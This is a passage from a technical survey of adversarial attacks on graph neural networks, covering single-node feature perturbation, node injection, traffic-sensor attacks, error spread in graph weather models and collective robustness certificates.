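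This can also explain the odd result on Twitter, where perturbing the chosen neighbour lowered accuracy to 55.8% but perturbing the target lowered it only to 80.1%. Suppose a target has 45 neighbours, of which one has no other links and the rest have 45 links each. After two layers, the target's own features have a weight of 0.03 in its representation, while those of the neighbour with one link have a weight of 0.05. A well-connected node can therefore depend more on the features of a neighbour with few links than on its own. The Twitter result varied by about 11 points between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

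Finkelshtein and colleagues also tried choosing the node to perturb by the size of the gradient of the target's loss, which requires access to the model. On the three citation networks, this reduced accuracy less than counting links did. On Cora, for example, accuracy was 64.4% with the gradient method and 61.2% with link counting. They believe that a single gradient is a poor guide to which of several harmful nodes will do the most damage after many steps.

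### Success from two hops and beyond

Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, reports much higher success at the same distance. The attack changes one node's features to make the network assign a target node to a randomly selected class. The network's weights stay fixed, so this is an evasion attack, despite the word "poisoning" in the title.

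Takahashi used 200 random combinations of target, class and perturbed node for each test. Takahashi calls one dataset Cora-ML, but its node and feature counts match Cora's. With a two-layer GCN, perturbing a random neighbour of the target succeeded every time on both Cora and CiteSeer. Perturbing a random node two hops away succeeded in 92% of cases on Cora and 100% on CiteSeer.

Finkelshtein and colleagues tried to force target nodes into a particular class from two hops away and succeeded in only 4.2% of cases on Cora and 8.8% on CiteSeer. The networks and graphs were similar, but the permitted changes were very different.

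Finkelshtein and colleagues allowed at most 14 whole words to change in Cora. Takahashi set no limit on the size of the change and let all 1,433 features take any value between 0 and 1. Takahashi's attack searched for the smallest change that worked, measured by Euclidean distance, but Takahashi counted any change that worked as a success, however large it was.

Small changes to many word features can shift the target's classification more than changing a few whole words. Suppose half of Cora's words, about 717, are absent from the perturbed paper, and each would push the target towards the wrong class by the same amount if added.

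| Change to the perturbed paper | Euclidean size | Total push |
|---|---|---|
| 14 words from 0 to 1 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 717 words from 0 to 0.037 | 1 | 27 |
| 717 words from 0 to 1 | 27 | 717 |

The second change is about a quarter of the size of the first but has almost twice the effect. In practice, some words matter more than others, which reduces the difference in effect, but the attack can still use all of them. The second change also has no equivalent in real text, because a word in Cora is either present or absent.

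Takahashi's results show how much the budget matters. With perturbations of size 1 or less, about 40% of the attacks from two hops away succeeded on Cora and about 80% on CiteSeer. More than half of the eventual successes on Cora needed larger perturbations. Finkelshtein and colleagues likewise found that accuracy kept falling as they let the attack change more features.

The budget probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Takahashi's search ran for up to nine rounds of 1,000 steps per attack, compared with 20 steps for Finkelshtein and colleagues, and the networks learned from more labelled papers. Running one attack under both budgets would show how much of the gap comes from the budget.

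### Distance and depth together

Takahashi also tested networks with three and four layers. The table shows success rates for a random perturbed node, with a dash where there was no test.

| Graph | Layers | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2 | 100% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Cora | 3 | – | – | 54% | 0% |
| Cora | 4 | – | – | – | 17% |
| CiteSeer | 2 | 100% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
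| CiteSeer | 3 | – | – | 87% | 6% |
| CiteSeer | 4 | – | – | – | 64% |

On Cora, the attack success rates follow the hop limit exactly. At the limit, success falls from 92% when the limit is two hops to 17% when it is four. So little of a change travels four hops that the attack usually fails there, even though it can change the features by any amount.

For CiteSeer, the 8% at three hops with two layers and the 6% at four hops with three layers should both be impossible under the hop limit. Takahashi doesn't explain either figure. An error in measuring distances or counting successes could have produced them, and it might affect other figures too.

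The table also can't show how depth alone changes the damage at a given distance, because of the missing tests. In a deeper network, a change two hops away can reach the classified node along more walks, but it is also mixed with more values from other nodes. The eight-layer test of Finkelshtein and colleagues varies distance at a single depth, so it can't show the effect of depth either.

### Which node two hops away

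Nodes at the same distance differ greatly in how easily they can flip a target's prediction. Takahashi ranked the nodes two hops from the target with a score that uses only the graph. For each neighbour a node shares with the target, the score adds 1 divided by that neighbour's degree. The score is high when the two share several neighbours or when a shared neighbour has few other links.

This is nearly the same as ranking by two-step walk weight under mean aggregation. That weight is a sum over the same linking neighbours, divided by a number that depends only on the target. Each degree in the sum is 1 higher because it includes the self-edge.

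| Node two hops away | Success, Cora | Mean size, Cora | Success, CiteSeer | Mean size, CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 99.0% | 4.8 | 100% | 2.7 |
| Lowest score | 89.5% | 44.7 | 97.0% | 48.3 |

The node with the lowest score needed a change about 9 times as large on Cora and 18 times as large on CiteSeer. The mean of 44.7 on Cora is larger than the greatest possible Euclidean distance between two papers (√1,433, or 37.9), so the sizes are probably squared distances. If so, the ratios between unsquared distances would be nearer 3 and 4.

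For 85% of the targets on Cora and 90% on CiteSeer, the node with the highest score was the one that needed the smallest change. Across all candidates, the rank correlation between score and size averaged 0.92 on Cora and 0.96 on CiteSeer. Takahashi tested only one node for each distinct score, and many targets may have only a few distinct scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The results are still good evidence that walk weights predict which nodes threaten a given target, and they come from real flips rather than derivatives.

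### Bystanders

An attack on one target node usually changes the predicted classes of other nodes too. Takahashi counted these additional changes on Cora, using a two-layer network and perturbing randomly chosen nodes.

| Distance to the target | Median bystanders | Mean bystanders | Attacks with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | 4 | 11.3 | 2% |
| 2 hops | 13.5 | 22.2 | 0% |

Attacking a target from further away flips more of the other nodes because flipping the target takes a larger change. On a long path with two layers of mean aggregation, 1/9 of a change reaches a node two hops away, 2/9 reaches each neighbour, and 3/9 stays at the perturbed node. A change just large enough to flip a target two hops away therefore moves the node in between twice as far, and that node flips too unless its margin is much larger than the target's.

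The counts are large compared with the rough estimate that a change can reach 16 papers in a two-layer network. That estimate uses the average degree, but nodes one or two steps from a random target tend to have more neighbors than average. The means are also far above the medians, so a few attacks, probably through hubs, must have flipped many more predictions than the rest.

Takahashi tried to keep the bystanders unchanged by penalising the attack for each one it flipped. The penalty reduced the mean number of flipped bystanders from 11.3 to 9.3 for attacks from one hop away, but hardly changed it for attacks from two hops away, where it was 22.1. Choosing a better-placed node to attack from helped more. The node with the highest score flipped 12.0 bystanders on average, compared with 23.1 for the node with the lowest.

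These numbers apply to Takahashi's attack with an unlimited budget. Finkelshtein and colleagues did not count changed predictions at nodes other than the target, so it is unclear how many there are when an attack can alter only 14 words.

### New edges and new nodes

A feature change has to travel along existing edges, but a new edge can connect two distant nodes directly. Finkelshtein and colleagues tested an attack that adds or removes one edge at a random node within reach of the target. On PubMed this lowered accuracy to 59.7%, compared with 74.3% when the attack changed the node's features instead. When the attack could add or remove any one edge in the graph, accuracy fell to 15.3%. On Cora, the any-edge attack lowered accuracy to 29.7%, while changing one edge at a random node lowered it to 70.5%, little more than a feature change did.

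Injecting a node adds both an edge and features to the graph. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) added one node with one edge for each target and left the trained GCN's weights fixed. They used samples of about 10,000 nodes each from Reddit and Products, and the 2,110-node version of CiteSeer. After the attack, the GCN misclassified 100% of the targets on Reddit, 98.60% on Products and 94.98% on CiteSeer.

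These rates include test nodes that the network misclassified before the attack, when the error rates were 8.15%, 21.01% and 22.04%. If those nodes stayed misclassified, the attack flipped about 94% of the correct predictions on CiteSeer and a larger share on the other two graphs.

The CiteSeer result also depended on how many words the new paper could contain. In the main test, it could contain as many as the real paper with the most words. When Tao and colleagues limited it to the average number, the error rate fell to 86.97%.

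The walk weights show why a new neighbour is so effective. Suppose the network is a two-layer GCN, the target and all the nodes around it have three neighbours each, and there are no triangles or other short loops.

| Perturbed node | Weight at the target |
|---|---|
| Existing node two hops away | 0.06 |
| Existing neighbour | 0.13 |
| New node attached only to the target | 0.22 |
| The target itself | 0.25 |

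A new node with one edge is an extreme case of the neighbour with the fewest links. It has almost as much weight as the target and over three times as much as a node two hops away. The attacker also chooses all of the new node's features, whereas an existing node keeps most of its original ones.

In a similar test on PubMed, Finkelshtein and colleagues attached one new node to each target, and accuracy fell from 78.5% to 10.1%, compared with 46.3% when they perturbed the target itself. The weights alone can't explain why injection did more damage, since the target's own weight is usually at least as large. The reason may be that the new node's features could vary more freely, as Finkelshtein and colleagues don't report a limit on them.

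One injected node can also flip several predictions. In a Reddit example from Tao and colleagues, one new node with one edge caused nine misclassifications. They also attacked groups of three targets, no more than two hops apart, with one new node that could have several edges. The average error rate among these targets rose from 3.89% to 92.62% on Reddit, from 16.28% to 95.42% on Products and from 19.70% to 63.51% on CiteSeer. In this test, they generated the new nodes with a separate network, which they had trained to do this quickly.

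### Injection studies since 2025

Recent attacks need less access to the model. Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks on Graph*, use only the prediction scores that a network returns when queried. Their attack also adds one node, connected by a single edge to the target. The misclassification rate was close to 94% on PubMed. An attacker can therefore achieve nearly the same effect without the network's weights or gradients. The test doesn't measure how damage varies with distance, since every injected node is adjacent to its target.

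In *GRAPHTEXTACK*, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026) attacked networks that use a language model to turn each node's text into features. They injected nodes before training, so the damage can also spread through the learned weights. Each new node took its features from real nodes of one class, and the attack chose the class and the edges. The table shows accuracy over the whole graph for one of the two types of network they tested.

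| Nodes injected, as a share of the graph | Cora | PubMed | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.95% | 71.65% | 75.44% |
| 1% | 73.99% | 60.78% | 71.95% |
| 3% | 65.75% | 48.43% | 68.23% |
| 5% | 62.02% | 42.05% | 66.61% |

If the rest of the graph behaves like the test set, each injected node at the 1% level caused about 7 extra errors on Cora, 11 on PubMed and 3 to 4 on Arxiv. At the 5% level, this falls to about 4, 6 and 2, so later nodes add less. The results also show that an injected node can do harm without unusual features. The most damaging of three attacks that rewrote the text of existing Cora papers altered text throughout the graph, but it lowered accuracy to 74.36%, about as much as injecting 1% of nodes did.

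### Accidental errors

Most of these experiments pick the perturbed node at random but search for the most harmful change to it. The 4-point loss from perturbing a random non-neighbour on Cora is therefore not an estimate of the loss from a random mistake at that node.

A few control tests more closely resemble ordinary errors. On PubMed, Finkelshtein and colleagues set all the features of the perturbed node to zero, as might happen if a record lost its text. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 77.8%, whereas the deliberate attack lowered it to 74.3%. The 0.7-point drop is about as large as the variation between runs, so the true effect could be close to zero.

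Unlike a deliberate attack, blanking a record makes the same change regardless of the target, so the loss can be used to estimate very roughly how many predictions flip per blanked record. Based on the estimate from degree and depth, a PubMed paper has about 20 other papers within two hops. If each has a 0.7% chance of flipping, blanking one paper causes about 0.14 extra misclassifications, or one for every seven papers blanked. Hubs would raise this average, and a different kind of data error could have a much larger effect.

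Tao and colleagues also injected nodes whose features they copied from a random existing node, and connected them at random to the targets or their neighbours. In the test with three-target groups, the error rate rose from 3.89% to 5.43% on Reddit and from 16.28% to 21.69% on Products, but fell from 19.70% to 16.49% on CiteSeer. The generated nodes had raised the same rates to between 63% and 95%, so nearly all of that damage came from the choice of features and edges.

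*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) measured the spread of small disturbances by distance in networks that forecast changes in a graph's state. It perturbed nodes at depths of 1 to 10 hops in chains and in graphs with hubs. After 20 forecast steps, the mean squared error per node stayed below 10⁻¹² in the chains and below 10⁻¹³ in the graphs with hubs. The figure for graphs with hubs excludes runs in which the forecasts diverged, where a small error might have grown. Because the task has no classes, the result can't be converted into a number of flipped predictions.

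Attack results don't set an upper limit on the harm from accidents either. The comparison between choosing nodes by gradient and by number of links shows that an attack may miss the worst change within its budget. Real errors can also exceed the budget. A program that mixes up two records could replace every word in a paper, far more than the 14 changes allowed in Cora, and a fault in data-preparation software could affect thousands of nodes at once.

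## Damage from a single sensor in traffic forecasting

Traffic models predict a number rather than a class, so even a small change that reaches a forecast alters it. Each node in a traffic graph is usually a road sensor, and edges connect sensors that are close together by road. A node's features are its recent readings, often 12 speeds taken five minutes apart. Many forecasting models combine temporal layers, which mix one sensor's readings across time, with spatial layers, which pass messages between sensors. Temporal layers don't carry a change to another sensor, but they let a false reading from up to an hour ago affect the current forecast.

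The usual hop limit applies when the edges are fixed and the model makes a single forecast. In *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021) perturbed a single sensor in each of three forecasting models that predicted only the next five minutes. The forecasts changed mainly at that sensor and at sensors one or two hops away, and the effect faded with distance.

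However, the limit may exclude few sensors. The Los Angeles graph has 207 sensors and an average degree of 14, so the rough estimate from degree and depth puts 197 of them within two hops, though shared neighbours would reduce that number.

### Forecasts fed back as inputs

To look further ahead, many models treat their own forecasts as new readings. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021), in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, write the first two steps as

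$$G^*_{t+1} = F(G_t, G_{t-1}, \dots, G_{t-N+1})$$

$$G^*_{t+2} = F(G^*_{t+1}, G_t, \dots, G_{t-N+2})$$

The model uses recent readings from all sensors to forecast the next time step, then feeds that forecast back in to predict the one after. With L spatial layers, each pass can carry a change at one sensor another L hops, so m passes can carry it up to mL hops. If readings are five minutes apart, a forecast 15 minutes ahead takes three passes, so a two-layer network can spread the change up to six hops.

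Suppose sensors are in a long row, and each forecast is the mean of the latest values at a sensor and its two neighbours. The table shows how much the forecasts change, in km/h, if one sensor's latest reading is 15 km/h too high.

| Forecast | Perturbed sensor | 1 hop away | 2 hops away | 3 hops away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes ahead | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 minutes ahead | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
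| 15 minutes ahead | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

In this example, feedback spreads the change over more sensors, but the total change stays at 15 km/h because the model only averages. A trained forecasting model can also enlarge a change at each pass.

Some models forecast all future steps in a single pass, so they don't feed errors from one step into the next. Even in models that do, a brief fault has only a temporary effect if each new round of forecasts starts from real readings. With 12 five-minute readings as input, a single false one drops out after an hour. The fault could have a longer effect if a false forecast led drivers to change their routes, since that would change the real traffic.

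### Links that the road map does not show

Some forecasting models learn their edges during training. Graph WaveNet, for example, learns vectors for each sensor and uses them to calculate a weight between every pair of sensors. A change at one sensor can then reach every other sensor in one layer, as it can with attention over all nodes, so the road map no longer shows which forecasts a faulty sensor can affect.

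DCRNN, another forecasting model, has fixed edges, but it processes the readings in time order and passes messages between sensors at every time step. A false reading from the start of the hour can therefore go through about a dozen rounds of message passing before the model makes its first forecast.

### One altered sensor

Liu and colleagues (2021) tested an attack on Graph WaveNet, DCRNN and STGCN, the last of which combines convolutions over time with convolutions over a fixed road graph. They used two datasets, one from 100 sensors in Los Angeles and one from 200 sensors elsewhere in California's monitoring system. The attack changed a single sensor's readings by up to 15 km/h and left the trained weights unchanged.

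An attacker would need to know future speeds to work out which changes cause the largest error, and these are not available. The attack instead pushes the forecasts towards the lowest speed in the dataset when traffic is fast and towards the highest when traffic is slow.

To choose which sensor to attack, Liu and colleagues calculated one fixed perturbation and applied it to candidate sensors in turn. They then attacked the sensor where it made the most forecasts wrong by more than 5 km/h. This search found the same sensor that testing every sensor did, in about 40% less time.

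The table shows how many of the 100 Los Angeles sensors had a rise in forecast error above each level.

| Network | Over 5% | Over 10% | Over 20% | Over 30% | Over 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCN | 69 | 61 | 40 | 17 | 1 |
| DCRNN | 82 | 65 | 45 | 26 | 0 |
| Graph WaveNet | 82 | 52 | 41 | 19 | 1 |

With a limit of 5 km/h, between 42 and 51 sensors still had a rise of more than 5%, but at most one had a rise of more than 30%.

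Liu and colleagues call these effects drops in accuracy, but the percentages are relative increases in error. A 30% increase raises an average error of 5% to 6.5%, or from 5 to 6.5 km/h on a road where traffic moves at 100 km/h. One sensor can affect most of the network, but most of the effects are modest.

The second table gives the average relative rise in error across the 200 California sensors, for forecasts 15 minutes ahead.

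| Perturbation | STGCN | DCRNN | Graph WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen sensor, up to 15 km/h | 15.2% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| Same sensor, random noise of the same scale | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Best-connected sensor, up to 15 km/h | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| All sensors, 2 km/h each | 15.4% | 15.6% | 16.2% |

Altering one sensor's readings by up to 15 km/h did about as much damage as altering all 200 by 2 km/h, although the changes to all 200 add up to 400 km/h at each time step. The method may explain part of the difference, because the attack on all sensors used a simpler calculation with only one gradient step.

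The damage spread widely even in STGCN, which has no learned edges and whose results were close to those of Graph WaveNet. The effect of feedback is harder to judge because the study did not compare repeated forecasts with single ones. It also did not group the damage by number of hops. In one example, the error rose substantially at a sensor on the same highway as the perturbed one and much less at another sensor.

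Random noise is closer to an ordinary fault than the designed perturbation is. At the most harmful sensor, it caused about a seventh to a ninth as much damage, and no sensor had a rise above 30%. Real faults can do more damage than random noise, which partly cancels out over 12 readings. A sensor stuck at zero, for example, gives the same wrong value every time.

Sensors can also fail by sending no data. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) removed from none to all of the sensor data at prediction time. The models that were most accurate with complete data often lost accuracy fastest as more data was removed, so accuracy on a clean benchmark is a poor guide to performance on an unreliable sensor network.

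### Several altered sensors

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) reports a higher figure for damage at neighbouring sensors. During the morning peak, accuracy fell by up to about 47% at neighbours and 60% at the perturbed sensors. However, the attack altered readings at 10% of the sensors in a San Francisco Bay Area network, or about 32 of 325, by up to half of the traffic speed.

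They also calculate percentages differently from the 2021 study, dividing the increase in error by the error after the attack instead of the original error. Their strongest attack on Graph WaveNet raised the average error from 1.98 to 6.13 mph, which they report as a 67.8% degradation. The increase is 211% by the 2021 study's method. If the 47% figure was calculated in the same way as the 67.8%, the error at the worst-affected neighbours rose by about 90%.

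Liu and colleagues (2022) also proved a limit on the total change:

$$\left\lVert Z^{(L)} - Z'^{(L)} \right\rVert_2^2 \le (\lambda\beta C)^{2L}\,\varepsilon^2\,\eta$$

Z and Z′ are the last layer's representations before and after the attack. C is the largest degree in the graph, η is the number of perturbed sensors, and ε is the largest change at any of them. λ limits the size of the learned weights, and β limits the slope of the activation function.

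The limit is very loose for networks that average. In the star with one hub and nine leaves, C is 10, counting the self-edge. If λ and β are both 1, the formula limits the total change after two layers to 100, measured as Euclidean length, for a unit change at the hub. Under mean aggregation, the actual length is 1.0. The proof allows every edge weight to be as large as 1, while the mean gives each of the hub's ten inputs a weight of 0.1.

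Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, argues that averages over a whole network hide serious local damage. Zhang tested five forecasters, including the three from the 2021 study, by attacking a connected corridor of five sensors. In the Bay Area network, the error on the corridor rose from about 2 mph to between 5.5 and 29 mph, while the error across the network barely changed. Even a 27 mph rise at five sensors adds only 0.4 mph to an average over 325.

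The 2021 attack raised the network's average error by a much larger percentage than Zhang's attack did. However, it was designed to find the sensor and readings that would disturb the whole network, while Zhang's was designed only to distort forecasts for the corridor. A 15% rise in an average error of 2 mph is also only 0.3 mph, which may look negligible beside the damage on the corridor.

Zhang's second attack imitates the start of a traffic jam. In one example, it lowered the readings on the corridor and at its immediate neighbours from 68.7 to 58.6 mph. Graph WaveNet then forecast 31 mph, although the true speed was 68.1 mph. Averaging alone could not turn a 10 mph drop in the readings into a drop of about 37 mph in the forecast. The network has probably learned that a slowdown at several neighbouring sensors often comes before a jam.

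Training Graph WaveNet on this kind of attack raised the forecast to 53.9 mph, still low enough to make the predicted travel time 26% too long. Such training also protected less well against wider attacks. An STGCN trained on attacks that reach one hop beyond the corridor had a corridor error of 13.7 mph under that kind of attack, 25.6 mph when the attack also altered sensors two hops away, and 34.8 mph when it extended to three hops.

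The studies disagree about which designs are safest. Zhu and colleagues recommend recurrent forecasters over those with attention, but Zhang found that the recurrent DCRNN was the most vulnerable of the five models and that STTN, which uses attention, was among the least vulnerable. All the experiments here use data from California except for one set from Hong Kong, and Bahi warns that the standard traffic benchmarks are few and cover few regions.

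### Why the best-connected sensor did less

In the 2021 tests on STGCN, perturbing the best-connected sensor raised the error by more than 30% at only 3 of the 200 California sensors, compared with 17 when the chosen sensor was perturbed. Perturbing the sensor with the largest total edge weight had even less effect. It badly affected one sensor and raised the error by an average of 3.2%. These results seem to conflict with the large total effect that hubs have under mean aggregation.

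Part of the gap exists because the chosen sensor was the most harmful of all 200, so any other sensor was likely to do less damage. The study doesn't report results for a typical sensor, so the best-connected one may still be more harmful than average. The results do show that counting links is a poor way to find the most harmful sensor.

Liu and colleagues (2021) suggest that a sensor's neighbours make it more robust because the network averages over them. This could explain why a hub's own forecast is hard to change, but not why a hub has so little effect on other forecasts. That effect depends on how many neighbours the hub's neighbours have.

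Suppose a sensor has 14 neighbours, and each of them also has 14. After one layer of mean aggregation, a 15 km/h change at that sensor moves its own forecast and each neighbour's by 1 km/h, for a total of 15 km/h. If the sensor instead has five neighbours, each with one other neighbour, the same change moves each neighbour's forecast by 5 km/h and the sensor's own by 2.5 km/h, for a total of 27.5 km/h. A hub in a dense cluster can therefore have many links but little effect on any one forecast. In the star, the hub has a large effect because its leaves have no other neighbours. This could explain the 2021 result, but a proper test would need the column sums of the sensor graph.

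Other comparisons between hubs and ordinary sensors give mixed results. Liu and colleagues (2022) perturbed equal numbers of sensors in four forecasters for the Bay Area. The table shows the average error in mph. A node's PageRank score tends to be higher when its neighbours have few other links.

| Network | No attack | Random sensors | Most links | Highest PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCN | 2.83 | 5.79 | 6.39 | 9.61 |
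| ASTGCN | 2.36 | 5.23 | 5.25 | 5.26 |
| Graph WaveNet | 1.98 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 4.86 |
| MTGNN | 2.15 | 5.47 | 4.93 | 4.80 |

For STGCN, sensors chosen by PageRank did much more harm than sensors chosen by number of links, as the dilution argument would predict. PageRank had no advantage for Graph WaveNet or MTGNN, which learn their own edges. When sensors were chosen by gradient instead, MTGNN's error reached 14.96 mph. Some sensors may therefore be hubs in the learned graph but not on the road map, although this attack also calculated its perturbations slightly differently.

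Zhu and colleagues found that attacking the best-connected sensors did less damage than attacking random ones, but much of this difference comes from their attack budget. The budget capped the total number of links the chosen sensors could have, so a budget of 50 allowed only a few of the best-connected sensors. It also distorts their comparison between cities, because 50 links covered about four average sensors in Los Angeles but about 25 in Hong Kong, where the average sensor has two links. Random attacks on one forecasting model changed the average forecast by 1.06 km/h in Los Angeles and 14.61 km/h in Hong Kong.

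In Zhang's tests, perturbing the five best-connected sensors caused the largest error in three of four settings. Those errors are at the perturbed sensors, so they don't show how far the damage spread. But they count against the idea that neighbours protect a hub's own forecast, unless the five hubs were close enough together to reinforce one another.

### Weather models

Graph-based weather models also feed their forecasts back as inputs. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) explains that GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and forecasts the next one. According to *KunPeng* (2025), a paper on an ocean model, GraphCast passes messages through 16 layers on a mesh of 40,962 nodes that combines links of several lengths. The mesh comes from dividing an icosahedron, a solid with 12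 corners, six times. A change at any node can reach one of the original corners in at most six hops, any other corner in at most three more, and any other node in at most another six. That is 15 hops at most, so 16 layers are enough for the change to reach the whole mesh.

Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024), in *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, tracked a local change through one six-hour forecast step. They compared two sets of 80 forecasts, one of which included an extra pressure observation from the North Pacific. The method for adding the observation also adjusts other variables, so the change was not confined to one node. After six hours, the horizontal pattern near the observation was similar in GraphCast and in a conventional physical model. But GraphCast, although it forecasts accurately, spread the change in ways that the real atmosphere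 would not. It did not produce the gravity wave that spread outward in the physical model, and its response was too strong and extended too far vertically.

The opposite approach starts from a forecast and traces which inputs affected it. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) did this with derivatives in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*. The model uses graph attention to take in observations and attention over limited windows to move them forward in time. Observations beyond a certain distance had exactly zero influence. For a storm that hit Ireland, the most influential satellite readings lay slightly to the west for a 24-hour forecast and further west for 48 and 72 hours. Influence therefore followed the movement of the weather, whereas averaging on a fixed graph would have spread it in all directions.

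Over longer periods, feedback can make a small change much larger. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) compared GraphCast weather forecasts from slightly different starting states. The differences shrank at first, then doubled about once a day from the third day until they levelled off. At that rate, a week of doubling would multiply a difference by about 128. Some growth is realistic because the atmosphere is chaotic.

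Even correct data can start an error that keeps growing. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, ran GraphCast for 30 days and then replaced its temperatures with values from a record of past weather at every six-hour step. Replacing temperatures at all 37 levels of the atmosphere made the model unstable, mainly at the highest levels. Not replacing them at the top 11 levels prevented this. Both experiments changed values across the globe, so they show how feedback can amplify a change but not how far a fault at one location would spread.

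## Proven limits on how many predictions one node can change

A certificate is a proof that no change of a stated kind can flip a prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one search found no harmful change within its budget, and a better search might find one.

Attacks therefore set an upper limit on the number of stable predictions, and certificates set a lower limit. If attacks flip 30% of a network's predictions and certificates cover 50%, then between 50% and 70% are stable. The 20% that are neither flipped nor certified may or may not be stable, because a missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists.

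The hop limit is the simplest certificate and covers every prediction beyond the reach of a changed feature. Other certificates also cover some predictions within reach. They guarantee only that the predicted class stays the same, so the class may still be wrong and its margin may still shrink. The certified ratio is the share of predictions with a guarantee, and the certified accuracy is the share that are both guaranteed and correct.

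### One altered graph for all targets

Early certificates for node classification covered one prediction at a time. Adding up these certificates gives a total for the whole graph, but *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that this total is too pessimistic. It is calculated as if the attacker could alter the graph differently for each target, when all predictions actually come from the same altered graph.

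Let f_n(G) be the predicted class of target n on the original graph G, and let G′ be an altered graph within the attacker's budget. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\sum_{n}\min_{G'}\mathbf{1}\left[f_n(G')=f_n(G)\right] \;\le\; \min_{G'}\sum_{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f_n(G')=f_n(G)\right]$$

The left side uses a separate worst-case graph for each target, while the right side uses a single worst-case graph for all targets and equals the number of predictions that are certain to survive together.

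Computing the right side exactly is usually infeasible, so Schuchardt and colleagues calculate a lower limit for it. They start from an existing certificate for each target, which gives a number p_n, the smallest number of changes for which the certificate no longer holds. They also use the target's receptive field, since changes outside it have no effect. For a single type of change, such as adding words, the limit is the solution of

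$$\min_{b,\,t}\;\; |T| - \sum_{n \in T} t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_m \psi^{(n)}_m b_m \ge p_n t_n \;\text{ for every } n, \qquad \sum_m b_m \le r$$

Here T is the set of targets, and the attacker makes at most r changes across the graph, b_m of them at node m. The number ψ_m^(n) is 1 if node m lies in the receptive field of target n, and 0 if not. The variable t_n is 1 if target n loses its guarantee, which requires at least p_n changes inside its receptive field. The attacker tries to remove as many guarantees as possible, and the program's objective is the number of targets that keep theirs.

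Suppose two targets have receptive fields that do not overlap, with p₁ = 4 and p₂ = 5, and the attacker can make six changes. Six changes are enough to break either guarantee, so separate certificates cover neither target. But breaking both takes nine changes, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least one prediction stays the same, though it does not identify which. If the receptive fields shared a node, five changes there could break both guarantees, and the collective certificate would also cover nothing.

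Solving the program with whole numbers takes too long on large graphs, so Schuchardt and colleagues allow fractions. In the example, the attacker could then use four changes on the first target and two on the second, breaking 1.4 guarantees and leaving 0.6. Allowing fractions can only help the attacker, so the result is still a valid lower limit on the number of surviving predictions. That number must be whole, so a limit of 0.6 means at least one prediction survives.

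### What the number 351 counts

On CiteSeer, the collective certificate raised the average certifiable radius from 7.18 to 351.73 deletions, each removing one word from one paper. The radius counts deletions across the whole graph of 2,110 papers, so it does not mean that a typical prediction withstands 351 deletions in its own neighbourhood.

The average is also an unusual one. If ω(r) is the certified ratio when the attacker can delete r words, the radius is

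$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_r r\,\omega(r)}{\sum_r \omega(r)}$$

A minority of very stable predictions can make this number large. If a certificate covered every prediction for up to 10 deletions but only a tenth of them for up to 1,000, the average radius would be about 455. A result for Cora-ML is easier to interpret. In a test that also allowed edge deletions, separate certificates covered half of the predictions for at most 6 deleted words, and the collective certificate did so for up to 39.

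These results are for a smoothed GCN, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and returns the most common class. The average radius also rose with another kind of base certificate, which covers added words for an unsmoothed GCN. On CiteSeer, it went from 17 to 971.

The method can also limit how many nodes the attacker controls. For a single perturbed node m with at most k changed features, the program reduces to a count:

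$$\text{predictions that } m \text{ can flip} \;\le\; \#\left\{n \in T : \psi^{(n)}_m = 1 \text{ and } p_n \le k\right\}$$

Making k changes to node m can flip only the predictions of targets within reach of m whose own certificates fail at k changes or fewer. If a hub can reach 100 papers, and the certificates of 30 of them fail at ten changes or fewer (p_n ≤ 10), altering ten of the hub's words can flip at most 30 predictions.

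The advantage disappears when the attacker can add edges anywhere. A new edge can bring any node into any target's receptive field, so every change has to be treated as able to affect every target. Schuchardt and colleagues consider added edges less relevant in practice. But in attacks on Cora, Chen and colleagues found that adding one edge flipped over five times as many predictions as deleting one.

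### Intercepting messages from a whole node

Certificates that count individual feature changes offer little protection against an attacker who controls a whole node. A paper in Cora-ML has 2,879 possible words, so a guarantee against seven changes covers only a small part of what such an attacker could change. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) presents a certificate for an attacker who controls up to ρ nodes and can give them any features, while the edges and learned weights stay the same.

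The model classifies the target node in thousands of random versions of the graph and predicts the most common class. In each version, it deletes each edge with probability p_d and masks each node's features with probability p_a, replacing them with a learned placeholder. A false feature can affect the target's classification in a version only if the feature's node is unmasked and at least one path from that node to the target keeps all its edges.

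The proof assumes the worst, that the attacker decides the vote whenever an altered message arrives. Let Δ be the probability that this happens. The attacker can then take a share Δ of the votes from the leading class and give the runner-up the same share, so the prediction is safe if

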